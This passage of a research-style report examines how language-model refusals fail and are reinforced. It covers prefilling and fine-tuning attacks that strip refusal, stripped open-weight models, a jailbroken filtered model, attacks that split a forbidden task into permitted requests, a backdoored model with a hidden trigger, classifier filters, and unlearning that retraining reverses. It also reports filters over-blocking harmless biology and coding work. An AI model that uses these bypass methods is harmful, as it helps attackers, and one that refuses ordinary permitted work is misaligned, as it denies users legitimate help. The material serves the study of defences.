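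Two further tests support this account. When the researchers started Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases, compared with almost none normally. When they fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates and 87.9 percent after six, and the first few tokens of its replies changed most. On this account, fine-tuning removes refusal in so few updates because it only has to change those first few tokens.

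### Making refusal deeper

If shallowness is the problem, training a model to refuse later in a reply should help. The team further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 safety examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the 330 harmful instructions.

| Class of attack | Original model | Deepened model |
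|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful reply supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for choosing tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

General quality fell only slightly. Judges preferred the deepened model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.8 percent for the original model. The attack in the third row still worked on nearly one request in five, so the opening of the reply probably doesn't fully explain the attack's success.

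The deepened model kept more of its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still removed them, although in several cases less completely. Teaching a model to refuse at more points in a reply protects it better against unusual inputs, but someone who can change the weights can train those later refusals away too.

Newer methods affect more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference tuning with a version that introduces training examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that if researchers insert a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the model's activations still carry a clear signal of harm deep inside a harmful reply. The signal became easier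 to detect as the harmful text grew longer. As with requests in low-resource languages, the activations contained information about harm, but the model did not refuse.

Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried to protect refusal during fine-tuning. They changed the training objective so that the probabilities of the first five tokens could change only slightly, while later tokens could change almost freely. After training on 100 harmful examples, attacks succeeded 4.6 percent of the time on Llama, instead of 88.9 percent, and 1.9 percent of the time on Gemma, instead of 81.6 percent. Llama benefited less from legitimate fine-tuning on school mathematics, scoring 37.4 percent instead of 41.7 percent, but lost very little on two other tasks.

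Guarding five tokens blocked most of the damage, which is good evidence for the mechanism. This defence is practical only for a company that runs the training on its own computers, because a person with downloaded weights can use the ordinary objective instead.

### What a few examples can and cannot teach

Ten examples fill a few pages at most and can't teach a model 11 kinds of wrongdoing, so whatever the fine-tuned models knew about the test questions must have come from earlier training. Similarly, training a model on a few conversations in which it gives out bread recipes might lead it to give out its soup recipe, but it can't learn from them how many lentils to use. The harmless data are even stronger evidence, because everyday instructions are unlikely to contain information about malware.

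The inference depends on the answers containing real expertise, which the early experiments established less well. GPT-4 judged whether a reply carried out a harmful instruction in violation of the companies' policies, not whether the advice would work. Some of the 11 categories, such as political campaigning, require little specialist knowledge. A jump from 1.8 to 88.8 percent therefore shows a large change in the model's willingness to comply, but is weaker evidence of what it knows.

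These experiments also lacked the control that a relearning test needs, but comparing models of different sizes is a rough substitute. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights, removing the safeguards exposed more dangerous capability in larger models. If the fine-tuning examples had supplied the expertise, small models should have gained about as much as large ones. The comparison is imperfect because larger models also learn more from the same examples. Still, both this result and the wrapper finding in small models fit the view that fine-tuning releases capabilities stored during pretraining.

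The quality of the answers needs to be measured separately. Fine-tuning can damage a model, and an evaluation from June 2026 found that models fine-tuned for particular tasks sometimes responded to safety tests with incoherent text. Automated judges were unreliable on such text, and whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model less safe could depend on the choice of test or judge. An incoherent reply is not a refusal, so a careless count may treat it as a success for the attacker. Incoherence may also hide knowledge that the model would have shown after gentler training.

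This casts some doubt on the 2023 figures for harmless fine-tuning, where the changes were moderate and depended on one test and one automated judge. It is unlikely to overturn the results for harmful examples, where the rate rose by 50 to 90 points. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that longer training on Alpaca did not always produce more harmful answers. They suspected that the model had overfitted, learning the training examples so closely that it became worse at answering anything else.

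The stable MMLU score that Lermen and colleagues reported is better evidence that knowledge survives, but it covers only general knowledge. The jailbreak tax experiments tested this more directly and found that fine-tuning refusals away reduced accuracy very little. However, their models had been made to refuse with less training than a developer would use, so a developer would need to test its own model to see whether the result holds.

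### Stripped models in circulation

Removing refusal began as a laboratory result, but models with their safeguards removed can now be downloaded. In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, on the news site Transformer. The tag does not prove that a model has stopped refusing, and one uploader reports that their version of a recent model still refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests. The total also probably includes many variants of the same few originals. Even so, *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, describes an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on models with their safeguards removed.

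The original models have become much more capable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, a seller of competing closed models, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after the researchers removed its restrictions. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the restrictions at about $1,200.

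A compliance rate of 100 percent adds little here, since simple attacks already got the released model to comply. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test, which shows that refusals can hide a model's abilities from evaluators as well as from criminals.

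GLM-5.3's refusal training was a weak safeguard on a substantial ability to exploit software bugs. The model built a complete working exploit for a known bug in a browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of such abilities, did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks in open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent, Mythos Preview on 6 percent and GLM-5.2 on none. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

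### Legitimate uses and missing attacks

People who remove refusal from models often have lawful reasons. A security professional looking for vulnerabilities in a company's network needs answers that a cautious model would refuse to give, and Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. The developer of one removal tool maintains that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and points out that nobody controls a model after its release. Both views appear in a Taiwanese report by 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

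Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either. In early October the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber work, but others with similar descriptions stayed up. Arditi, whose team found the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a way for users to customize a model without removing nearly all its limits.

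Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disputes how much harm has followed. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, and that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. This is a reasonable argument against alarm, but a month is a short time and attackers rarely announce which model they used. The lack of attributed attacks also doesn't affect the technical claim, because a capability can be easy to recover even if nobody has yet used it for a serious crime.

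### Screening by closed providers

A company that fine-tunes a closed model for customers can inspect their data, choose which models to offer and test the result. In 2023 these checks were weak. OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi, Zeng and colleagues submitted. A GPT-4 judge flagged all of them, so better screening was already possible. None of the systems the team tried, including the GPT-4 judge, flagged the ten examples that encouraged obedience. No screen could easily reject the Alpaca dataset without also rejecting much of what honest customers upload.

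Adding examples of refusals to a customer's data helped more. When the team mixed 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, still far above its original 1.8 percent. An ordinary audit of the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. The researchers trained one version that gave harmful answers to only 4.2 percent of plain test requests but to 63.3 percent of requests containing a hidden trigger.

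Providers have also limited which models customers can fine-tune. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that in late 2025 Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, with safety measures in place. For OpenAI, it lists GPT-4.1 and o4-mini but not GPT-5. Withholding a model from fine-tuning blocks this route to its capabilities whether or not its refusals would survive the training, because customers cannot change its weights.

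### OpenAI's worst-case study

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all these controls. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous skilled attackers could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal rates apply only to the version a developer ships, which attackers can change. They considered an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

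The developer first trained its own model to comply with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could keep its performance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. This result confirms the second premise for refusals that came from real safety training instead of artificial ones.

The team then went beyond removing refusals and trained the model to do better at biology and hacking challenges. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute gains like this partly to the lost refusals and partly to new skill, so not all of the rise can count as latent capability. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite extra training for that task.

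The fine-tuned model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity even after this training. OpenAI had assumed that refusal would not survive, and it based its decision to publish the weights on this finding about the model's capability.

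That argument fits gpt-oss-120b and the autumn of 2025 better than it fits later models. By September 2026 an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and a developer who ran the same study on such a model could get a very different result. OpenAI also weighed how much the release would add to what people could already download, and found that another open model scored about as well on most biology tests. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but over many releases each model can raise the baseline for the next, and small additions can become a large one without any developer having assessed the total.

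## Deeper safety training and filters around the model

OpenAI was about to publish the weights, so it assumed that its refusals would fail. A developer that keeps the weights private can rely much more on blocking, and it may not need a list of every route. Whatever form a request for the soup recipe takes, the model has to work out the recipe and put it in the reply. A safeguard that acts on the reply, or on the activations that lead to it, might therefore stop requests in forms that nobody has thought of.

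Blocking dangerous knowledge also lets a developer keep it available to vetted users with lawful uses for it, such as security professionals, whereas deleting it would take it away from everyone.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Ordinary refusal training makes a model comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which a small change in wording can alter. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example in which OpenAI's o3 refused one request but fully answered a reworded request for the same information. They propose safe-completion training, which scores the model's answer instead of classifying the user's intent.

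In its first stage, a model sees each prompt together with OpenAI's safety policy. It chooses between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. A second model discards any unsafe answers, and the model in training learns to produce the rest from the prompt alone. Reinforcement learning then gives each new answer a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

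Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe safety violation. If the soup company used this method, handing over the recipe might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt apology might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. Explaining how lentil soups work in general, without quantities, might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so training would favour that response.

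The team compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, with the refusal-trained o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained a pair that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, the new method improved safety on prompts with unclear intent but made little difference on malicious ones. It also seems to make unsafe answers less harmful. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

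Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on honest users as helpfulness on a four-point scale, not as a rate of wrong refusals. In the matched pair, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless prompts, so there is no sign that the extra safety came from refusing more of them. Human reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30 percent, but they rated about one answer in ten from the safe-completion model as unsafe. The prompts came from ordinary traffic, so the results provide little evidence about attackers who search for a weakness.

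### Training on the activations

Latent adversarial training looks for failures inside the network before anyone has found an input that causes them. The researcher runs a harmful request through the first few layers and searches for the small change to the activations that makes a refusal least likely. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change, and the search begins again. In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimize

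max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss(activations + δ)

where δ is the change to the activations, ε limits its size, and the loss is high when the model fails to refuse. If jailbreaks that look quite different to a reader disturb the activations in similar ways, resistance to the disturbance should carry over to jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested this on three versions of Llama 2 7B. They suppressed each version's own refusal direction and gave it 520 harmful requests. The ordinary chat model still refused 20.4 percent of them, and the version with latent adversarial training refused 16.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The third version, trained against changes to the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, refused 38.1 percent.

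Latent adversarial training seems to have made refusal easier to find in the model's activations. Two directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54 percent in the ordinary model. But the model with this training held up better against directions taken from the other two versions. The experiment used one small, old model, and the result matters mainly for models with open weights. The 520 requests were all harmful, so the experiment didn't measure how often the model wrongly refuses harmless ones.

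Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not aim for a refusal at all. Researchers record a model's activations on harmful text, then train a copy of the model to minimize

a × max(0, similarity to the old activations on harmful text) + b × distance from the old activations on harmless text

with a and b setting the balance between the two parts. A copy that begins a harmful answer soon loses its thread and stops making sense. The method targets the internal state from which the model writes such an answer, so in principle it doesn't matter which input led there. Its inventors reported far fewer successful attacks, with little loss on standard tests and a small rise in wrong refusals. It still learns from examples of harmful text, so whether it covers a new kind of harm is an empirical question, and a person with the weights can try to train the old activations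 back. Some researchers therefore combine it with filtered training data.

### Classifiers around the model

Many providers also run classifiers, separate AI systems that read an exchange and can stop it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models describes a two-stage filter for cyberattacks. A probe reads the main model's activations on all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A language model trained as a classifier then examines the flagged exchanges, and the system combines its result with the probe's to decide whether to block them.

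Anthropic trained this filter on examples of forbidden exchanges, versions of them altered to resemble the jailbreaks the company worried about most, and attacks from automated red-teaming systems. The filter still learns from examples, but these can include many more forms of attack than people would write by hand.

The company also covers unknown routes with a safety margin. It sets the filter to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly lets through only those requests. A wider margin affects more honest users.

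### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend important software, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. When one of Fable's classifiers is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's launch post, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and in the rest Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

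Fable is an unusually clear example of route blocking. With the classifiers set to block outright, it made no progress on Anthropic's cyberattack tests, although the same weights without the classifiers had the strongest cyber abilities of any model. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those tests. More than 1,000 hours of paid bug hunting produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

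Fable's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that they also kept several independent organizations from fully evaluating Fable, which refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100 percent.

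Within three days, Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable resumed the next day.

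Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as a minor one that reached only into the safety margin. When the company tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it lists reproduced the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. By this account, the attackers found an open route, but it did not give them access to the abilities the filters were meant to guard. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but outsiders could check its claim about other companies' models.

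The government's concern is still understandable. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too great a cyber risk to release publicly without safeguards. The public version's safety therefore depended largely on the filters.

### The price of broad filters

Anthropic responded with a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour, but the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In September, Anthropic relaxed some restrictions. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, probably including some of the work that the June classifier had blocked. It still blocks searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's task.

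At launch, Fable's biology filter blocked almost all biology queries, because Anthropic thought a single misuse could be catastrophic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained about harmless requests being blocked, and that some described sessions stopping partway through a task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

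Most of the biology requests that Fable had been passing to a weaker model were therefore acceptable by Anthropic's own later standard. It is harder to judge how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, because the company gives no rate and says only that it verified that the classifier still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, again have identical weights, so differences in their results show the effect of the filters. Mythos 5.1 built 222 browser exploits in a test of the same design as the one in which GLM-5.3 built 50 in 410 attempts. It also wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on another browser. Anthropic did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers fired throughout these tests and reduced its performance to almost exactly that of Opus 4.8.

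The filters also reduce performance on legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding through a command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8, according to Anthropic's comparison table as reproduced by claudefa.st, an unofficial site. The two models have identical weights, so the most likely explanation for the 5.1-point gap is that the filters interrupted some harmless tasks. The loss is moderate for a general user but much larger for a security engineer who needs the blocked work.

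System prompts, like classifiers, involve a tradeoff between safety and wrong refusals. The system card compares models accessed through the API without a system prompt to the same models on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The tests covered seven languages, with the classifiers turned off.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API → chat site | Harmless requests refused, API → chat site |
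|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.9% → 99.5% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% → 98.5% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% → 99.2% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7% → 99.5% | 0% → 0.34% |

A few paragraphs of instructions removed most of the unsafe answers, while adding refusals for fewer than one in 100 harmless requests. Fable 5.1 had the worst results without the instructions. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to answers about illegal drugs, in which Fable 5.1 declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. These answers often discouraged drug use, and the grading was deliberately strict.

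### Known and unknown techniques

Anthropic reported that its June classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic had already seen that technique and trained against it, so the figure is almost no evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported. The retraining against past-tense requests had the same limit.

If 1 percent of attempts using the known technique still got through, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic adds that in the rare cases when an attempt gets through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

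Tests in which attackers choose their own methods are better evidence about unknown routes. In one Anthropic test, an automated attacker could call the model 400 times, see when a filter had blocked it, and go back to try something else. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the attacker succeeded 4.5 percent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6 percent against Fable 5. Two outside companies sent Fable 5.1 a total of more than 13,000 prompts, and neither got a working exploit from the model alone. An automated attacker from a third company, Gray Swan, got useful information from 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries.

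These are strong results for a public-facing system, and much stronger than the figures for refusal training alone, but they cover a limited number of people and hours. Mowshowitz also objects to how Anthropic reports them. The company says it found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, meaning one that is powerful, broad, easy to use and easy to discover. He points out that it could say the same if it had found a jailbreak that narrowly missed just one of those criteria.

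### Limits in theory

The results of Glukhov and colleagues and of Ball and colleagues, introduced earlier, suggest that no filter could be proved complete, but both depend on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to filters that judge computer programs. The theorem implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether running it would have a given effect, so no filter can sort all programs into harmful and harmless without error. However, this result covers programs of any length and running time, and it concerns filters that never err in either direction. A filter that may wrongly block harmless programs can avoid the problem, in the extreme case by blocking all code. Anthropic's safety margin also allows harmless code to be blocked, which inconveniences honest programmers.

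The argument about private codes applies only when the checker doesn't know the code, but a provider can usually see the whole conversation, including any instructions that set up the code.

The possibility that users will combine harmless pieces is harder to dismiss, because testers have already done it. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside companies that tested Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours testing it. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without revealing the overall aim. Six sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with the help of a second, weaker model that supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would have done about as well without Fable, which would mean Fable added little, but this is a prediction, not a measured result. It may also become less accurate as Fable's answers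 to permitted requests improve.

Ball and colleagues' proof about fast filters gives a formal reason for the safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues called for. The proof assumes that the filter judges the prompt separately from the model, and that the model will solve a hidden puzzle and then act on what it finds. It doesn't cover a probe that reads the model's activations, because such a probe can use the work the model has already done on the request. The probe may still be unreliable, since the harm may be hard to read from the activations.

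### Cost and detection

Both results show that a way past the filter exists, but not how long it would take to find. For a provider that can watch its users, the search time may matter more. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them require enough time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. The hypothetical safety case by Clymer and colleagues relies on the same idea.

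A simple model shows how much detection can add. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and gets the attacker's account closed with probability d, and otherwise the attacker tries again. Then

chance of success before the account closes = p ÷ (p + d)

With p at 1 percent and d at 10 percent, an attacker has about a 9 percent chance of success, compared with 63 percent for 100 undetected attempts. But using ten accounts raises the chance to about 61 percent, so detection works only if new accounts are hard to obtain or the provider can link them. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that spread across many requests, which reduces privacy for every customer.

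The argument is strongest for harms that need many successes, such as breaking into hundreds of companies. It is weaker for biology, where one detailed answer might be enough and closing the account afterwards would not undo it. Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology at launch and narrow the filter later follows from this difference.

Safeguards also have to keep improving with the models. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" needed for more capable models. The pause partly supports the case for blocking, because it shows a developer testing its filters against a standard and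 holding models back when the filters fall short. But it also shows that filters good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, and a competitor under more commercial pressure might release its model anyway.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, though never zero. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay was partly meant to tighten security around the weights. Classifiers, account bans and stored traffic all depend on that security. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the classifiers and would face only the model's own refusals, which a small amount of fine-tuning can remove.

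## Removing knowledge after training

Filters, account bans and refusals all leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer who uses unlearning aims to remove it by changing the trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills but keeps the rest, ideally for far less than the cost of training a new model. If this worked on the soup model, no clever question could extract the recipe, because the model would no longer contain it.

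### Two aims

Unlearning first attracted attention because of privacy law. When a person asks a company to delete their data, retraining the model without it is usually too expensive, so researchers looked for a cheaper way to get an equivalent model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call a model that never saw the data an oracle.

A more modest aim is to stop the model from producing the material. Deeb and Roger separate the two aims with a definition. Suppose the soup recipe calls for 200 grams of lentils. If unlearning has removed that fact, the final weights should look no different, apart from random variation in training, from those of a model that had learned 250 grams instead. In symbols,

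I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the fact, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Many methods try to make a model's outputs look like an oracle's, but start from weights that already contain the knowledge.

### How RMU works

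Together with WMDP, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which later studies often use as a test case. RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set represents what the model should lose. For biology, it consisted of scientific papers that experts had used for the WMDP questions, but not the questions themselves. The retain set represents everything else and came from Wikipedia.

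Before training, the developer picks a random direction in the model's activations and keeps it fixed. Training then runs text from both sets through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two parts, both measured at one chosen layer:

forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖new activations − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖new activations − original activations‖²

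total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here u is the random direction, c is a large number, and α sets how strongly training protects the model's other abilities. The forget loss pushes the activations on all forbidden text towards the same large, meaningless values, which later layers have difficulty processing. The retain loss keeps the activations on other text where they were. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the two goals as scrambling activations on hazardous data and leaving the rest unchanged. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. In a soup model treated this way, the activations for a sentence about the soup would turn into noise partway through the network, while a sentence about bread would be processed normally.

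On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.0 to 28.2 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by only one point, to 57.1 percent. Of three older methods, the one that worked best on biology lowered accuracy there only to 43.8 percent, and it lowered MMLU accuracy by almost seven points. RMU also lowered accuracy on the 122 unpublished biology questions, so the loss extended beyond the public test.

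RMU was less precise within a subject. Scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions dropped sharply, although scores on college biology and college computer science held up. The retain set of Wikipedia articles gave little information about which biology to remove and which to keep, but RMU worked less well when the retain set was closer to the forbidden material. Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

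Two of the researchers' own attempts to recover the knowledge failed. Linear probes of the activations did barely better than guessing. An automated search for text that would draw out an answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The researchers tried this search on just two questions. They still suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes few layers, and fine-tuning an unlearned model on the whole forget set did restore hazardous knowledge. They proposed RMU mainly for closed models, where companies can apply unlearning as the last step before giving customers access, and left relearning in open-weight models to future work.

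### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning gives any protection that refusal training does not. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B: one trained with RMU, one with a general-purpose unlearning method called negative preference optimization (NPO), and one trained by ordinary preference tuning to refuse questions on the same subjects. They assumed the attacker had the model's weights. Most of their attacks either left the weights unchanged or trained the model on text largely unrelated to the test questions, so any knowledge they recovered must already have been in the model.

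The original model scored 64.4 percent on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows how the other three models scored before and after each class of attack.

| Class of attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adding optimized text to the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
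| Suppressing directions in the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The retain-set examples covered related material that the models were supposed to keep, such as general biology. All three models recovered completely with 1,000 of these examples.

RMU left the least readable knowledge in the intermediate layers, but it was also the easiest to reverse. This would make sense if RMU mainly shifts activations away from their usual values, because undoing that shift lets the later layers work as before. NPO was harder to reverse, but it lowered MMLU scores by six points, compared with one for RMU.

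The model trained to refuse had the lowest score of the three before any attack. Its refusal training covered exactly these subjects, and evidently disrupted its multiple-choice answers as well as making it refuse. This qualifies the earlier finding that WMDP bypasses refusals. A score near 25 percent is therefore poor evidence that knowledge was removed, since ordinary refusal training can produce one.

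Li and colleagues tried an attack with optimized text, without success. Łucki and colleagues adapted this type of attack to the defence and raised RMU's score by 24 points, so the earlier failure was poor evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

In the experiment described earlier, Deeb and Roger divided the forgotten facts into five groups of 157, fine-tuned the unlearned models on four and tested them on the fifth. They did this for the years of twentieth-century events, for categories of MMLU, and for a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. To unlearn the facts, they used RMU, trained the model on wrong answers, or raised its loss on forbidden text while lowering it on other text.

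Their figure of 88 percent is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Guessing inflates the recovery rate. If the original model scored 64 percent on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 56 percent. That is 80 percent of the distance between guessing and the original score, so most of the knowledge would still have been recovered. Retraining brought back most of the forgotten years even when the team used RMU so heavily that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25 percent.

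The results differed for facts that the model had learned late. The team invented names and birth dates, fine-tuned a model on them, and then tried to remove them. RMU again mostly hid the facts, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35 percent. A model that had never learned the dates reached 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining, so little was left to recover. A short round of fine-tuning may store facts in shallow changes that are easy to reverse, which fits the wrapper finding. Tests on invented facts may therefore make an unlearning method look much more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

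Deeb and Roger also checked their test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birth dates by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of the dates. Accuracy on the hidden dates fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining brought it back to 83 percent, level with accuracy on the dates that the model had not been trained to hide.

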